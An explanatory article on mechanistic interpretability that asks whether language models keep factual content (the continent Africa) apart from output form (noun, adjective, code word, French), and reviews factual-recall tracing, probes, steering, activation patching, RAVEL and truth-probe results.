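# Whether language models represent output form and factual knowledge separately

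## How a transformer recalls a fact, and how researchers look inside

A large language model is a neural network that takes in text and computes the probability that each word or word fragment in its vocabulary comes next. Almost all current models use a design called the transformer. Training on large amounts of text stores many facts in the network's parameters (the numbers that training adjusts), so a model given "What continent is Kenya in?" will usually continue with "Africa".

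The same fact can be expressed in other ways. A model told to reply with an adjective should answer "African". If the question lists options, the right reply may be the letter B. A prompt can also define an arbitrary code in which "dax" stands for Africa. In French, the answer is "Afrique". Africa is the *factual content* of all five answers, and the noun, adjective, letter, code word and French word are different *output forms* for it. In *From Parameters to Answers*, Wei, Fang and colleagues (2026) asked models from three families to name the continents of countries using nouns, adjectives or codes. Much of the evidence on the Kenya question comes from their study.

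A model could keep content separate from form in several senses, all of them about its internal numbers. Testing any of them requires knowing roughly how a transformer arrives at an answer.

### From a question to word probabilities

The first step is to split the text into *tokens*, which are words or pieces of words. The model then looks up each token's vector, a long list of numbers, in a table and passes these vectors through a series of *layers*. GPT-2 XL, a 1.5-billion-parameter OpenAI model used in many early experiments, has 48 layers; the 3-billion-parameter Qwen model in the main experiment by Wei and colleagues has 36. The vector at one token position after one layer is called a *hidden state*. A 20-token question therefore produces 720 hidden states in that Qwen model, and in most experiments researchers read or alter only a few of them.

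Each layer has two parts. The first, attention, moves information between positions using several *attention heads* that work in parallel. For a given position, each head computes a weight for that position and every earlier one, mixes their states according to the weights, and adds a transformed version of the mixture to the position's own state. Because information never flows from later tokens to earlier ones, the hidden states at "Kenya" are the same whether the prompt later asks for a noun or an adjective.

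The second part is the *feed-forward layer*, which many papers call an MLP. It processes each position separately, multiplying the state by one matrix of weights, applying a simple nonlinear function, and multiplying by a second matrix. One can picture it as a lookup table in which the first matrix detects a pattern and the second outputs whatever goes with it. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) gives an idealised case, where a single large weight connects a unit for "Golden Gate Bridge" to a unit for "in San Francisco". Real networks represent far more features than they have neurons and spread each feature over many neurons. *Deep Learning Models Also Recall Features* (2026) acknowledges that its own diagram simplifies this.

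Neither part overwrites the state. Each adds to it:

h(ℓ) = h(ℓ−1) + a(ℓ) + m(ℓ)

Here h(ℓ) is the hidden state at some position after layer ℓ, and a(ℓ) and m(ℓ) are the contributions from attention and the feed-forward layer. Researchers call this running sum the *residual stream*. Whatever an early layer adds stays in the sum unless a later layer cancels it. Because the state is a sum, it makes some sense to ask what happens when part of it is removed.

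After the last layer, the model multiplies the state at the last position by a matrix with one row per vocabulary token. This gives each token a score, its *logit*, and the softmax function converts the scores into probabilities. "Africa", "African" and "Afrique" usually begin with different tokens, so by this point the state has to favour one form of the answer as well as one continent. How it comes to favour both is an open question.

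### The standard account of factual recall

The usual account of how a model gets from "Kenya" to "Africa" comes from two papers on GPT models. In *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022) took prompts such as "The Space Needle is in downtown", which GPT-2 XL completes with "Seattle", and ran each one three times. The first, "clean" run was unaltered. In the second, "corrupted" run, they added noise to the vectors of the subject's name, which lowered the probability of the right answer by 18.6 percentage points on average over 1,000 facts. In the third run, they kept the noise but put back a single hidden state from the clean run to measure how much of the right answer's probability it restored.

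The end of the prompt in the last layers stood out, as expected, since the output comes from there. So did the last token of the subject's name in the middle layers, where restoring one state at layer 15 recovered 8.7 points. Restoring only the feed-forward contribution at that token recovered up to 6.6 points, while restoring only the attention contribution recovered 1.6. The researchers concluded that feed-forward layers recall properties of the subject while the model processes its name, and that attention later copies the result to the end of the prompt.

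In *Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models*, Geva, Bastings and colleagues (2023) traced the intermediate steps of recall in GPT-2 and the larger GPT-J by blocking attention from the last position to chosen earlier positions. Blocking attention to the subject in the middle and upper layers cut the probability of the answer by up to 60%. Blocking attention to the remaining words, which express the relation ("continent" in the Kenya example), cut it by 35–45%, and this effect occurred in earlier layers.

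To see what the subject's state contains, they also applied the model's final scoring step to it early and listed the 50 highest-scoring tokens. For "Iron Man" the list included "Marvel", "armor" and "Stark". In the upper layers, close to half the tokens also occurred in Wikipedia passages about the subject. That share fell by about 88% when the researchers switched off the early feed-forward layers at this position, and by less than 30% when they switched off attention instead.

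On this account, early feed-forward layers add associated material to the state at "Kenya", perhaps Nairobi and Swahili along with Africa, a step Geva and colleagues call *enrichment*. The relation "continent" moves to the last position, and attention heads in the upper layers then extract the matching attribute, Africa, from the Kenya state. Geva and colleagues observed this extraction in 68.2% of their GPT-2 prompts, counting a prompt if the model's eventual answer was the top token when the output of some attention layer was scored on its own. The same token had ranked only about 1,000th on average in the subject's state, so the heads were doing more than passing on the most prominent item there.

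Geva and colleagues counted a success when the top token matched the output token. A head that carries the fact that Kenya lies in Africa and a head that carries the word "Africa" would both count as successes, so this measure doesn't separate factual knowledge from output form. Separating them requires prompts that ask for the same fact in different forms.

### What later work has revised

The enrichment step has held up fairly well. *The Intrusion Pathway* (2026) reports that in Llama, Mistral and Qwen models of 7 to 8 billion parameters, feed-forward layers at the subject's last token still favour words associated with that subject over those associated with other subjects.

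The idea that recall happens in one compact place has less support. Hochman, Shapira and Goldberg (2026), in *Factual Retrieval in LLMs Is a Redundant, Distributed and Non-Contiguous Process*, searched for the smallest set of layers that must process a subject before the model can give the right attribute. They tested 2,000 facts in each of two models. The subject's state was ready early, after layer 5 of 32 on average in Llama 3.1 8B and layer 8 of 36 in Qwen3 8B. Getting it ready still took several layers, and 33% of the paths through them in Llama and 79% in Qwen skipped at least one layer. For about 80% of the facts, the search also found a second, deeper path that could do the same job. Hochman and colleagues leave open whether a model ever uses the second path in normal operation, so it may be used only when an experimenter intervenes.

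The roles of attention and feed-forward layers in recalling facts may also depend on the model. Choe, Cho and colleagues (2025), in *Do All Autoregressive Transformers Remember Facts the Same Way?*, repeated the older experiments on 17 models and found the familiar pattern in GPT and most Llama models. In Qwen models, early attention mattered more than the feed-forward layers. Their tests did not all agree. Restoring early attention in a small Qwen model helped a great deal, but severing the most important attention layer removed only 8% of the measured effect, compared with 84% for the corresponding feed-forward layer. Choe and colleagues think information can bypass a severed attention layer, and attention again appeared important when they blocked the output of five consecutive layers. The study used 100 facts per model, so it is stronger evidence against generalising from GPT-2 than for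 a particular account of how Qwen recalls facts.

The last stage also involves more than one mechanism. Chughtai, Cooney and Nanda (2024), in *Summing Up the Facts*, describe several separate contributions that are each too weak alone but add up to the right token. Niwa, Kaneko and Inui (2026), in *Tracing How Language Models Integrate Temporal Anchors into Factual Recall*, studied facts that depend on a date, such as the club Cristiano Ronaldo played for in 2010 or in 2020. The year affected the answer by two routes. It altered the state at the subject's name, and the last position also drew on the year directly, with feed-forward layers near the top turning it into a preference for one club. Niwa and colleagues tested only years, but an instruction about output form is also a condition in the prompt, and it could in principle take either route if it comes before the subject, but only the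 second if it comes after.

Researchers still dispute where the parameters store a fact. In *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023) found that the layers identified by tracing are often not the best ones to edit.

### Reading a hidden state and changing it

The simplest tool for reading a state is a *linear probe*. To build one for the Kenya example, researchers record the last-position state for questions about many countries, label each state with the correct continent, and fit a matrix W and a vector b so that

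ŷ = g(W h + b)

predicts the label, where g turns scores into a choice of continent. They then try the probe on countries that played no part in the fitting. A second probe, with the labels "noun" and "adjective", could look for the output form in the same states. In effect a linear probe measures how far a state lies along certain lines in the space of hidden states. Such a line is a *direction*, and a flat space that a few directions span is a *subspace*.

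The other tools are *interventions*: they change a state in the middle of a run and let the remaining layers carry on from there. *Deletion* removes whatever a state has along one direction r:

h′ = h − [(h − b) · r] r

where r has length one and b is a reference point, for instance the midpoint between the states for the Kenya question and a China question. If "Africa" then loses ground to "Asia", the model was relying on that direction. Doubling the subtracted term gives a *reversal*, which pushes the state over to the China side.

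*Steering* instead adds a direction v to the state h, giving h′ = h + αv, where α sets the strength. Researchers commonly compute v as the average state under one condition minus the average under another, such as questions that call for an adjective minus questions that call for a noun. If adding v changed "Africa" to "African" and also "Asia" to "Asian", that would be evidence that v controls form without changing content.

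*Activation patching* copies a state from one run into another. A researcher saves a state from a run on the Kenya question, swaps it into a run on the China question and checks whether the answer changes from Asia to Africa. Meng and colleagues' restored run was a form of activation patching, and *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) lists "causal tracing" and "interchange intervention" among the method's other names. Wei and colleagues patched the entire last-position state at layer 32 of Qwen and switched the preferred continent in all 96 of their test questions. However, patching a whole state transfers everything in it at once, including the country, the continent and, if the two questions call for different forms, the form.

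### Present is not the same as used

A probe can show that a hidden state contains information, but showing that the model uses it requires an intervention. Yetman (2025), in *Representation in large language models*, illustrates the difference with a map of Toronto, which carries information about the streets and also about the ink available at the printer's factory. A person finding the way downtown uses only the information about the streets. Hidden states can likewise contain what *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) describes as "leftover" information from earlier processing, which later layers never use. A probe that scores badly may simply be too weak to detect the information. A more elaborate probe, according to earlier work cited by Belinkov (2021) in *Probing Classifiers*, may infer features that the network itself does not use.

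The Kenya question is a clear example of the gap. Wei and colleagues took the difference between the Kenya state and the China state, removed the part that their measurements tied to continents, and used the remainder as a direction representing which country the question names. When they reworded the questions, the state's position along this direction identified the right country every time at all 36 of Qwen's layers. Yet deleting the direction detectably hurt the answer only at layers 28 to 36. A plausible reason is that later layers can still retrieve the country from the word "Kenya" after an early deletion at the last position.

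Detecting whether a model uses a direction requires a control, because a big enough change to a hidden state will lower the probability of "Africa" even if the direction of the change is meaningless. Wei and colleagues therefore compared each edit with eight random changes of the same length, and counted only the damage beyond that of the most harmful one. They measured damage to the margin, the log probability of the right continent minus that of the paired wrong one. Beyond this control, deletion at layer 32 reduced the margin by 2.4 units (95% interval 1.7 to 3.0) and reversal reduced it by 7.2. Even so, the model still preferred the right continent in all 96 questions after deletion, and reversal flipped its preference in only 15.

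Steering experiments need the same precaution. *How Far Can You Steer?* (2026) reports an average gain of 0.124 in the intended direction of behaviour, compared with almost none for random vectors of equal length. Vectors built from the same examples with shuffled labels did no better than the random ones. The shuffled-label control is useful because random vectors may be too easy to beat. In *When Does Activation Steering Change What a Model Computes From?* (2026), a Qwen model responded to several structured directions that were not specific to the task, though a Llama model did not. Comparisons across output forms also need the same random vectors for every answer format, as in *What Does Activation Steering Control?* (2026), so that a difference between formats cannot come from a different random draw.

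An intervention is harder to interpret when it has no effect. If Hochman and colleagues are right that most facts have a backup path, a model could normally rely on a state and still answer correctly after an experimenter damages that state. For patching, *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* (2023) found that the choice of metric and the way of corrupting the prompt can change which components appear to matter, and offered tentative evidence that some corruptions make a model behave abnormally.

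## What it would mean for form and knowledge to be separate

Before measuring whether a model represents form and content separately, a researcher has to decide which differences between answers count as form. For most answers, a difference counts as form if someone who needed the fact would learn the same thing from both versions, as with "Africa" and "Afrique". Other answers are harder to classify, and a mistake in classifying them affects every later measurement.

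"Africa" and "African" both pass the test for Kenya, but adjectives can be ambiguous for other continents. "American" could refer to North America, South America or the United States, so a model that answers in adjectives may give less information than one that answers in nouns.

Numbers raise a similar problem. Mount Kenya is 5,199 metres high, or about 17,057 feet. Anyone can convert one figure into the other, so the unit is a matter of form. But a model asked for the height in feet has to do some arithmetic or remember a second number, so a wrong answer in feet doesn't prove that it lacks the fact. Rounding the height to "about 5,000 metres" removes content, because nobody can recover the original figure from it.

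The hedge in "Kenya is probably in Africa" is a matter of style if the model was prompted to sound tentative about everything, but it reflects the model's factual knowledge if it appears only when the model assigns Africa a low probability. A refusal supplies no factual content, so it isn't another form of the answer "Africa". The model may still represent the fact internally, but a refusal leaves an empty cell in a crossed design, where every fact appears in every form.

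Some facts are about wording. In the answer to "What is the French word for Africa?", the French word "Afrique" is itself the content. The boundary between form and knowledge therefore depends on the question as well as on the words in the answer.

Researchers who work on style also disagree about what counts as style. Earlier work on style embeddings (vectors meant to capture how a text is written) usually treats positive or negative sentiment as style. Wibisono and Wang (2026), in *Causal Inference with Unstructured Treatments*, point out that reversing the sentiment can change what a text tells the reader, so they say whether sentiment counts as style depends on the application. That seems right for a restaurant review, since the main fact in it may be that the food was bad.

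### Five senses of "separate"

Take two continents, Africa and Asia, and two forms, noun and adjective. Let h(c, f) be the average hidden state at the end of questions whose answer is continent c in form f. Code Africa and noun as +1, and Asia and adjective as −1.

Content and form are *readable apart* if one linear probe finds the continent whatever the form, and another finds the form whatever the continent. There must be fixed vectors w and v, and constants a and b, for which

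sign(w · h(c, f) + a) = c  and  sign(v · h(c, f) + b) = f

in all four combinations.

The state is *additive* if it is a sum of one part that depends only on content and another that depends only on form:

h(c, f) = m + p(c) + q(f)

where m is the average of the four states. The step from Asia to Africa is then the same vector for nouns as for adjectives. Any mismatch between the two steps is the interaction,

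I = [h(Africa, noun) − h(Asia, noun)] − [h(Africa, adjective) − h(Asia, adjective)]

and additivity requires I = 0.

Content and form are *orthogonal* if their directions are at right angles. Let u be the step from Asia to Africa, averaged over the two forms, and let s be the step from adjective to noun, averaged over the two continents. Orthogonality means that

cos(u, s) = (u · s) / (|u| |s|) = 0

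With more continents and more forms, continent and form each have a subspace instead of a single direction, and every direction in one subspace must be at right angles to every direction in the other.

Those three definitions describe the hidden state. Content and form are *changeable apart* if interventions on one leave the other's effect on the output intact. Changing the content should turn "African" into "Asian" and never into "Asia". Suppose F is the part of the state that supposedly holds the content, and F ← c′ means setting it to the value it has for continent c′. The requirement is that

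answer(h(c, f) with F ← c′) = continent c′ in form f

for every c, c′ and f, with a matching requirement for changes of form.

Finally, content and form are *stored apart* if they depend on different weights. One could then split the parameters into θ_C and θ_F so that

P(continent | question; θ_C, θ_F) is the same for every θ_F

and the choice of form is likewise the same for every θ_C. No transformer meets this condition literally, because wrecking any essential layer ruins every answer. A more reasonable version asks whether moderate edits, or further training, can alter one and leave the other alone. The geometry of the states doesn't settle this. A single feed-forward matrix can write content and form along perpendicular directions, and two different layers can write along the same direction.

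### Why the state alone does not settle control

It would be convenient if a researcher could establish that content and form are changeable apart by measuring the states. A small constructed example shows one way this can go wrong. The numbers don't come from any model. Suppose the hidden state has three coordinates, (c, f, cf), so the third is the product of the other two:

| Answer | c | f | State (c, f, cf) |
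|---|---|---|---|
| Africa | +1 | +1 | (1, 1, 1) |
| Asia | −1 | +1 | (−1, 1, −1) |
| African | +1 | −1 | (1, −1, −1) |
| Asian | −1 | −1 | (−1, −1, 1) |

A probe on the first coordinate identifies the continent perfectly in both forms, and a probe on the second identifies the form perfectly for both continents. The average step from adjective to noun is (0, 2, 0), which is at right angles to every change of continent in the table. Content and form look cleanly separate by these measurements.

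The state moves by (−2, 0, −2) from "Africa" to "Asia" and by (−2, 0, 2) from "African" to "Asian". The dot product of these two steps is 4 − 4 = 0, so the same change of continent moves the state in perpendicular directions in the two forms.

Suppose the later layers choose between the adjectives using the third coordinate, where −1 means African and +1 means Asian. A researcher finds the Africa-to-Asia step from the nouns and adds it to the state for "African". The result is (−1, −1, −3). The probe on the first coordinate now outputs Asia, so the intervention appears to have worked. But the third coordinate has gone from −1 to −3, which makes the model more likely to output "African" than before.

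The product coordinate makes this state non-additive, with an interaction of (0, 0, 4). Something close to the perpendicular steps occurs in real models. Opiełka, Rosenbusch and Stevenson (2026) report in *Causality ≠ Invariance* that function vectors for the same relation are nearly orthogonal across question formats.

Additivity would rule out this particular failure, but it wouldn't guarantee control either, because the later layers are nonlinear. Drop the product coordinate and let the state be (c, f). It is now readable, additive and orthogonal, all exactly. Let a feed-forward layer with two units compute the preference for Africa over Asia as

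preference = max(0, c + f) − max(0, −c + f)

For nouns, where f = +1, this gives +2 for Africa and −2 for Asia. For adjectives, where f = −1, it gives 0 for both. Changing the form from noun to adjective therefore removes the effect of the content, although a probe can still read the continent from the state without error. A model built like this could produce the correct noun but would choose between the adjectives at chance.

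Controlling form and content separately doesn't require orthogonal directions, either. Suppose the state is (c + f, f), where c is content and f is form, and later layers compute content by subtracting the second coordinate from the first. The content direction is (1, 0) and the form direction is (1, 1), so the cosine between them is 0.71. But a step along the content direction leaves f unchanged, and a step along the form direction leaves content unchanged because it adds the same amount to both coordinates, which the subtraction cancels.

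### Testing control with RAVEL

*RAVEL* (Huang, Wu and colleagues, 2024) is a benchmark that tests whether one attribute of an entity can be changed without changing the others. It covers cities, Nobel laureates, verbs, physical objects and occupations. A city's attributes, for example, include its country, continent, language, time zone, latitude and longitude. The method being tested has to find a feature, usually a subspace of the hidden state, that encodes only one of these attributes.

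The test uses activation patching on that feature alone. Suppose the feature is meant to hold the continent. As the model processes "Paris is in the continent of", the researchers replace the feature's value with its value from a sentence about Tokyo. The answer should change from Europe to Asia. They then make the same replacement for "People in Paris speak". The answer should stay French, and a change to Japanese would mean that the feature also carries the language.

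For an attribute A and feature F, the scores are

Cause(A, F) = share of questions about A whose answer changes to the other entity's value

Iso(A, F) = share of questions about other attributes whose answer stays the same, averaged over those attributes

Disentangle(A, F) = ½ [Cause(A, F) + Iso(A, F)]

"Iso" stands for isolation. Both halves are necessary, because swapping the whole hidden state changes every attribute at once. In Llama2-7B, a 7-billion-parameter model from Meta, that swap scored 40.5% on entities not used to fit the features.

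The best method scored 60.1% on new entities and 65.6% on new prompt wordings. It searches for a subspace by training on patched runs, rewarding changes to the target attribute and penalising changes to other attributes. Without the penalty, the same kind of search scored 56.5% and 57.3%. Sparse autoencoders, which break a state into many features without using labels, scored 48.6% and 46.8%, even though Huang and colleagues used labels afterwards to pick the relevant features.

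These scores are less impressive than they look, because an intervention that did nothing would score about 50% under the formulas, with perfect isolation and no causal effect. Each score is also the best across the model's 32 layers on the test data. The best method clearly beat doing nothing but fell far short of clean separation.

The average hides large differences between attributes. Language and continent could be separated, but none of the five supervised methods separated country from language or latitude from longitude. The failure for country and language is perhaps unsurprising, because knowing the country is usually enough to know the language. Latitude and longitude are only weakly correlated, but both are numbers in similar ranges. Attributes with the same kind of answer may be harder to separate, which would matter for output form, though the benchmark wasn't designed to test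 that.

The results also depended on the layer. For the country a city is in, the method found a feature with a fairly strong causal effect from layer 8 onward, but isolation rose from 0.5 at layer 8 to 0.8 at layer 16. A researcher who looked only at layer 8 would have concluded that the attributes were much more entangled than they appeared at layer 16. Huang and colleagues intervened only at the last token of the entity's name, so attributes that don't separate there could still separate elsewhere.

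RAVEL separates facts about an entity from one another. The same test needs a small change for form and content, because a single answer expresses both. Suppose a researcher copies the content feature from a question whose answer is "Asia" into a question whose answer is "African". If form and content can be changed separately, the new answer is "Asian". An answer of "Asia" would mean that the feature also carried the noun form, and "African" would mean that copying the feature had no effect on the output.

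### Why a cosine near zero proves little

Many studies report angles between directions instead, since angles are cheap to compute. In a space with thousands of dimensions, though, two directions chosen at random are already almost perpendicular. To see why, take one of them as an axis. The cosine is then just one coordinate of the other, which has length one. Its d squared coordinates sum to one, so each averages 1/d, and a typical cosine has size

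1/√d

The cosine between two random directions in d dimensions has a standard deviation of 1/√d. Llama2-7B has hidden states with d = 4,096, so the standard deviation is 1/64, or about 0.016, and around 95% of random pairs have cosines between −0.03 and 0.03. A cosine of 0.01 between a content direction and a form direction is therefore typical of two random directions. Real hidden states vary much more along some directions than others, which can make chance cosines larger, so shuffled labels give a safer baseline, as in steering experiments.

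A near-zero cosine is more informative when there was reason to expect a large one. If the content direction from nouns and the content direction from adjectives are nearly perpendicular, they are not the same direction. They could still have something in common, as the shared first coordinate in the constructed example shows. A probe fitted on both forms together wouldn't show how much they share. If two perpendicular directions d₁ and d₂ encode the continent in the two forms, a probe along d₁ + d₂ can detect it in both, even if the model treats the directions as unrelated. Fitting the probe on one form and testing it on the other avoids this problem.

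The angle between the content and form directions also depends on the choice of coordinates. In the last constructed example, the two directions in the state (c + f, f) had a cosine of 0.71. Subtracting the second coordinate from the first changes the state to (c, f) and makes the directions orthogonal. If the next weight matrix undoes the subtraction, the model's answers stay exactly the same.

At the output of a language model this freedom is exact. *The Lattice Representation Hypothesis of Large Language Models* (2026) sets out the algebra. Let λ be the final hidden state and γ(y) the row of the output matrix for token y. The token's logit is λ · γ(y). For any invertible matrix A and any fixed vector γ₀, replace them with

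λ′ = A⁻ᵀ λ  and  γ′(y) = A (γ(y) − γ₀)

The new logit is λ · γ(y) − λ · γ₀. The subtracted term is the same for every token, so the softmax gives the same probabilities as before. The matrix A can make almost any pair of directions perpendicular, and the model's output gives no basis for choosing one A over another.

In 2024, Park, Choe and Veitch proposed choosing the *causal inner product*, a rule for measuring angles that makes causally separable concepts orthogonal. Concepts are causally separable if they can vary independently, as a word's continent and its part of speech plausibly can. The proposal is useful because it relates the directions that probes measure to the directions that steering changes, as the survey *Beyond the Black Box* (2026) explains. But if a researcher picks the inner product to make separable concepts orthogonal, finding them orthogonal is no further evidence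 that the model separates them.

*Intricacies of Feature Geometry in Large Language Models* (Golechha, Bushnaq and colleagues, 2025) argues that orthogonality results of this kind are trivially true in high-dimensional spaces. The version on the forum LessWrong includes a control in which a random, untrained output matrix shows the same geometry as a trained one after whitening, a transformation that removes correlations and gives every direction equal variance. Trained models may still have meaningful geometry, but the reported pattern can't distinguish a trained matrix from a random one.

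Yao, Li and Liu (2026), in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action*, turn the dispute into a question about which inner product a claim assumes. They also point out that a probe and a steering vector are different kinds of object, although a computer stores both as lists of d numbers. If the coordinates change by h′ = Ah, a steering vector v becomes Av, while a probe w becomes A⁻ᵀw. The cosine between two steering vectors can therefore change. The product of a probe and a steering vector can't:

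(A⁻ᵀ w) · (A v) = w · v

This suggests that it is better to measure how much a content probe's reading changes after a step along the form direction than to measure the angle between a content direction and a form direction. In the example with the cosine of 0.71, the content probe is (1, −1) and the form direction is (1, 1). Their dot product is zero in either set of coordinates, so the step doesn't change the probe's reading. As with any probe, this doesn't show what the later layers use.

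Some angles may still be meaningful. Transformers normally rescale a state by its size before each layer processes it, so the intermediate computation depends more closely on ordinary lengths than the final softmax step does. Yao and colleagues accept that the geometry of one trained network is a fact about that network, but they ask for evidence from several training runs before anyone treats it as more general. Linear structure has stronger theoretical support than angles do. According to *Beyond the Black Box*, a 2024 theorem shows that, under certain conditions, such linear properties hold either in all models with the same output distribution or in none.

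### Why the split needs paired data

The definitions above assume that the researcher knows which answers give the same continent and which have the same form. Without those labels, the data may not determine what "form" is.

In the constructed example, suppose Africa and Asia are equally common, nouns and adjectives are equally common, and continent and part of speech vary independently. Then the pair (c, f) takes each of its four values a quarter of the time, and so does the pair (c, cf). A method that uses only how often the different points occur therefore cannot distinguish f, which separates nouns from adjectives, from cf, which groups "Africa" with "Asian" and "Asia" with "African", even though cf is a bizarre notion of form.

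In *Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (2018), Locatello, Bauer and colleagues proved that when several independent continuous factors generate a set of data, there are infinitely many ways to mix them into new factors without changing the distribution of the data, even though every new factor depends on every old one. So even if a method recovers the original factors, the observations alone can't show that it has.

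Locatello and colleagues also trained more than 12,000 models, using six methods on seven image data sets. Random seeds and training settings seemed to matter more than the choice of method, and the researchers couldn't identify the well-separated models without labels. They acknowledge that the theorem leaves room for methods that exploit some special structure in real data. Such methods need assumptions about that structure, though, and they want researchers to state those assumptions.

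Pairs of examples can supply the missing information. Von Kügelgen, Sharma and colleagues (2021), in *Self-Supervised Learning with Data Augmentations Provably Isolates Content from Style*, studied learning from two versions of the same image, such as an original and a copy with different colours. In their model, a function g generates both versions:

x = g(content, style)  and  x̃ = g(content, changed style)

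Under suitable conditions, a learner trained on such pairs provably recovers the content, up to an invertible transformation. This holds even if style depends on content, which is useful for language because people tend to write about different topics in different ways.

The guarantee covers only "content" in the theory's sense, which is whatever both members of every pair share. Part of speech, for example, counts as content if it is the same within every pair, but as style if some pairs match "Africa" with "African". An invertible transformation can also mix the recovered content in complicated, nonlinear ways, so the theorem doesn't guarantee that a linear probe could read it or that it would be orthogonal to anything else.

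These results concern what a learner can discover from data. A researcher can still test an existing language model with labelled facts and forms, using a crossed design to provide the pairs. The results also explain why a probe fitted in one form can mislead. In the three-coordinate example, c and cf are identical for every noun, so training on nouns alone doesn't determine which one a probe uses. A probe that weights them equally gives zero for every adjective.

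Wibisono and Wang applied the pairing idea to text embeddings, vectors that represent whole passages. They first tested two existing style embeddings on short template reviews, in which the food or drink was the content and the adjectives were the style. A probe could tell food from drink with 97% accuracy from one embedding and 96% from the other, so both "style" vectors contained a lot of content. They then trained their own encoder to split an embedding into a content vector and a style vector. They trained it to give texts with the same content similar content vectors and texts with the same style similar style vectors, and to allow the original embedding to be rebuilt from both. This worked on the template reviews, where predicting food or drink from the style vector succeeded only 52% of the time, about the same as guessing.

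They also proved that a perfect score on all three requirements means content and style are perfectly separated. The proof assumes that the two vary independently and together determine the embedding. The template reviews met the independence assumption by construction, because any adjective could go with any food.

Wibisono and Wang had less success with real headlines. They took 20,000 from general news sites and had a Llama model write two variants of each. One variant had the same content in a different style, and the other had the same grammatical structure but used different nouns, verbs and adjectives to describe university life. The trained encoder could reconstruct the original embeddings well, but it didn't separate content from style well. When the researchers combined the content of a headline about Western Australia's abundant lettuce with the style of one about investing in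 sustainable food, the result was "How to farm in Australian wildlife: Sexy New Zealand". It kept the opening "How to" and the colon from the style example but didn't mention lettuce.

The "style" that the encoder learned was mostly grammatical structure. The instructions for making the pairs had defined style that way, and Wibisono and Wang attribute the failure to style supervision that was too narrow. Formality and directness, for example, can vary while the grammar stays the same, and the pairs did little to train the encoder to represent such choices as style.

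## Reading facts and form from hidden states with probes

Much of the evidence on whether a model represents facts independently of their wording comes from *truth probes*. A truth probe takes the hidden state at the end of a complete statement, such as "Kenya is in Africa" or "Kenya is in Asia", and predicts whether the statement is true. If the model represents the fact independently of the wording, the prediction should still be right when the statement contains a typo, has an odd word order or is in another language.

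In 2023, Azaria and Mitchell trained one of the early truth probes, a small neural network with three hidden layers. Researchers still use their True-False data set, a collection of simple statements on six topics. Also in 2023, Marks and Tegmark argued that a linear probe is enough, and that the direction separating true statements from false ones is consistent across tasks.

These experiments mostly vary the wording of the text the model reads, not the form of the answer it is about to give, so they provide only indirect evidence about output form. Researchers usually score the probes by AUC (also written AUROC), the probability that a randomly chosen true statement gets a higher score than a randomly chosen false one. Guessing gives an AUC of 0.5, and perfect separation gives 1, or 0 if the probe has the labels reversed.

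### What a probe score is worth

Probes can read form from hidden states. *How Language Directions Align with Token Geometry in Multilingual LLMs* (2025) reports that linear probes identified which of five languages a text was in with over 90% accuracy at every layer after the initial lookup of token vectors, in all six models tested. Nonlinear probes improved on this by less than one percentage point on average.

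A probe with enough parameters may reach high accuracy by memorising which label goes with which word, even if the hidden state doesn't encode the label. In 2019, Hewitt and Liang proposed the *control task* to check for this. In the Kenya example, a researcher would assign every country a random continent, keep that assignment fixed across all questions, and train a second probe to predict it. The model's hidden states shouldn't encode these made-up continents, so any success on countries seen in training comes from memorisation. The *selectivity* of a probe is its accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task.

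*Model Internal Sleuthing* (2025) used probes to identify a word's dictionary form and its inflection, such as plural or past tense. Linear probes were at least as selective as nonlinear ones in most models and layers. The main exception was Turkish, where a nonlinear probe sometimes extracted more, especially for dictionary forms.

Choosing the best-scoring layer can also inflate a probe's score. Vicidomini (2026), in *The Anatomy of a Truth Direction*, tested a truth direction in a small Qwen model on 45 pairs of common facts, then repeated the procedure 200 times with the true and false labels randomly swapped within pairs. Picking the best layer each time gave an average AUC of 0.588, rather than the 0.5 expected by chance, and one run in twenty exceeded 0.664. With the correct labels, the direction reached 0.938, so layer choice explains only a small part of its success.

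A probe can also use the identity of the last word if it reads the state there, at "Africa" in one statement and at "Asia" in the other. Vicidomini therefore ended every statement with a full stop and read the state at the full stop. Without it, the AUC before the first layer averaged 0.534 across six models.

Even a well-controlled probe may be recovering something obvious from the text. *How High Is 0.6?* (Garg, 2026) compares each probe's score with a *floor*, the score that simple features of the input can achieve without the model. It applies this comparison to four influential studies that claimed models represent geography, the state of a board game, truth and users' demographics. Some of the claims held up, but the text alone largely explained others.

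### When a probe fails on new wording

Negation is the best-known case in which a truth probe works on one wording and fails on another. In the Qwen model Vicidomini tested, a direction fitted on affirmative statements separated true from false in new affirmative statements with an AUC of 0.981. On negated statements its AUC was 0.079, meaning it nearly always ranked false statements above true ones.

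It would be wrong to conclude that the model had lost track of the truth, since random guessing would have given 0.5. A more likely explanation is that the probe had learned something close to truth but not identical to it:

| Statement | Is it true? | Does the continent match the country? |
|---|---|---|
| Kenya is in Africa | yes | yes |
| Kenya is in Asia | no | no |
| Kenya is not in Asia | yes | no |
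| Kenya is not in Africa | no | yes |

For affirmative statements the last two columns are identical, so the training data can't determine which property the probe uses. For negated statements they are opposites. A probe that detects matching names would therefore be right almost every time on the first two rows and wrong almost every time on the last two. The hidden states still encoded whether a statement was true. When Vicidomini averaged the truth directions from affirmative and negated statements, the combined direction scored 0.954 on negated ones.

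Whether a probe trained on affirmative facts also works on negated ones depends on the layer. *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* (2026) trained probes on simple affirmative facts at each layer. The probes were nearly perfect on these from layer 4 onward, but their AUC on negated facts was about 0 in layers 4 to 10. In the middle layers, the same kind of probe worked on both. Early layers may associate "Kenya" with "Africa" before the model has combined this with "not". A researcher who chose a layer by its score on affirmative facts could easily have picked layer 4, where the probe ranks negated facts in reverse.

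There are therefore two measurements to keep apart:

transfer = AUC of a probe fitted on the original text and tested on the altered text

separability = AUC of a probe fitted on altered text and tested on other altered text

Low transfer with high separability means the information is present but arranged differently. Low separability is more serious, because even a probe trained on the new wording can't separate true statements from false ones. A probe can also fail when its training examples don't distinguish truth from what the model has been told to answer. *The Truth Was Never Gone* (2026) reports that truth can remain linearly recoverable in this case, even though the probe misses it.

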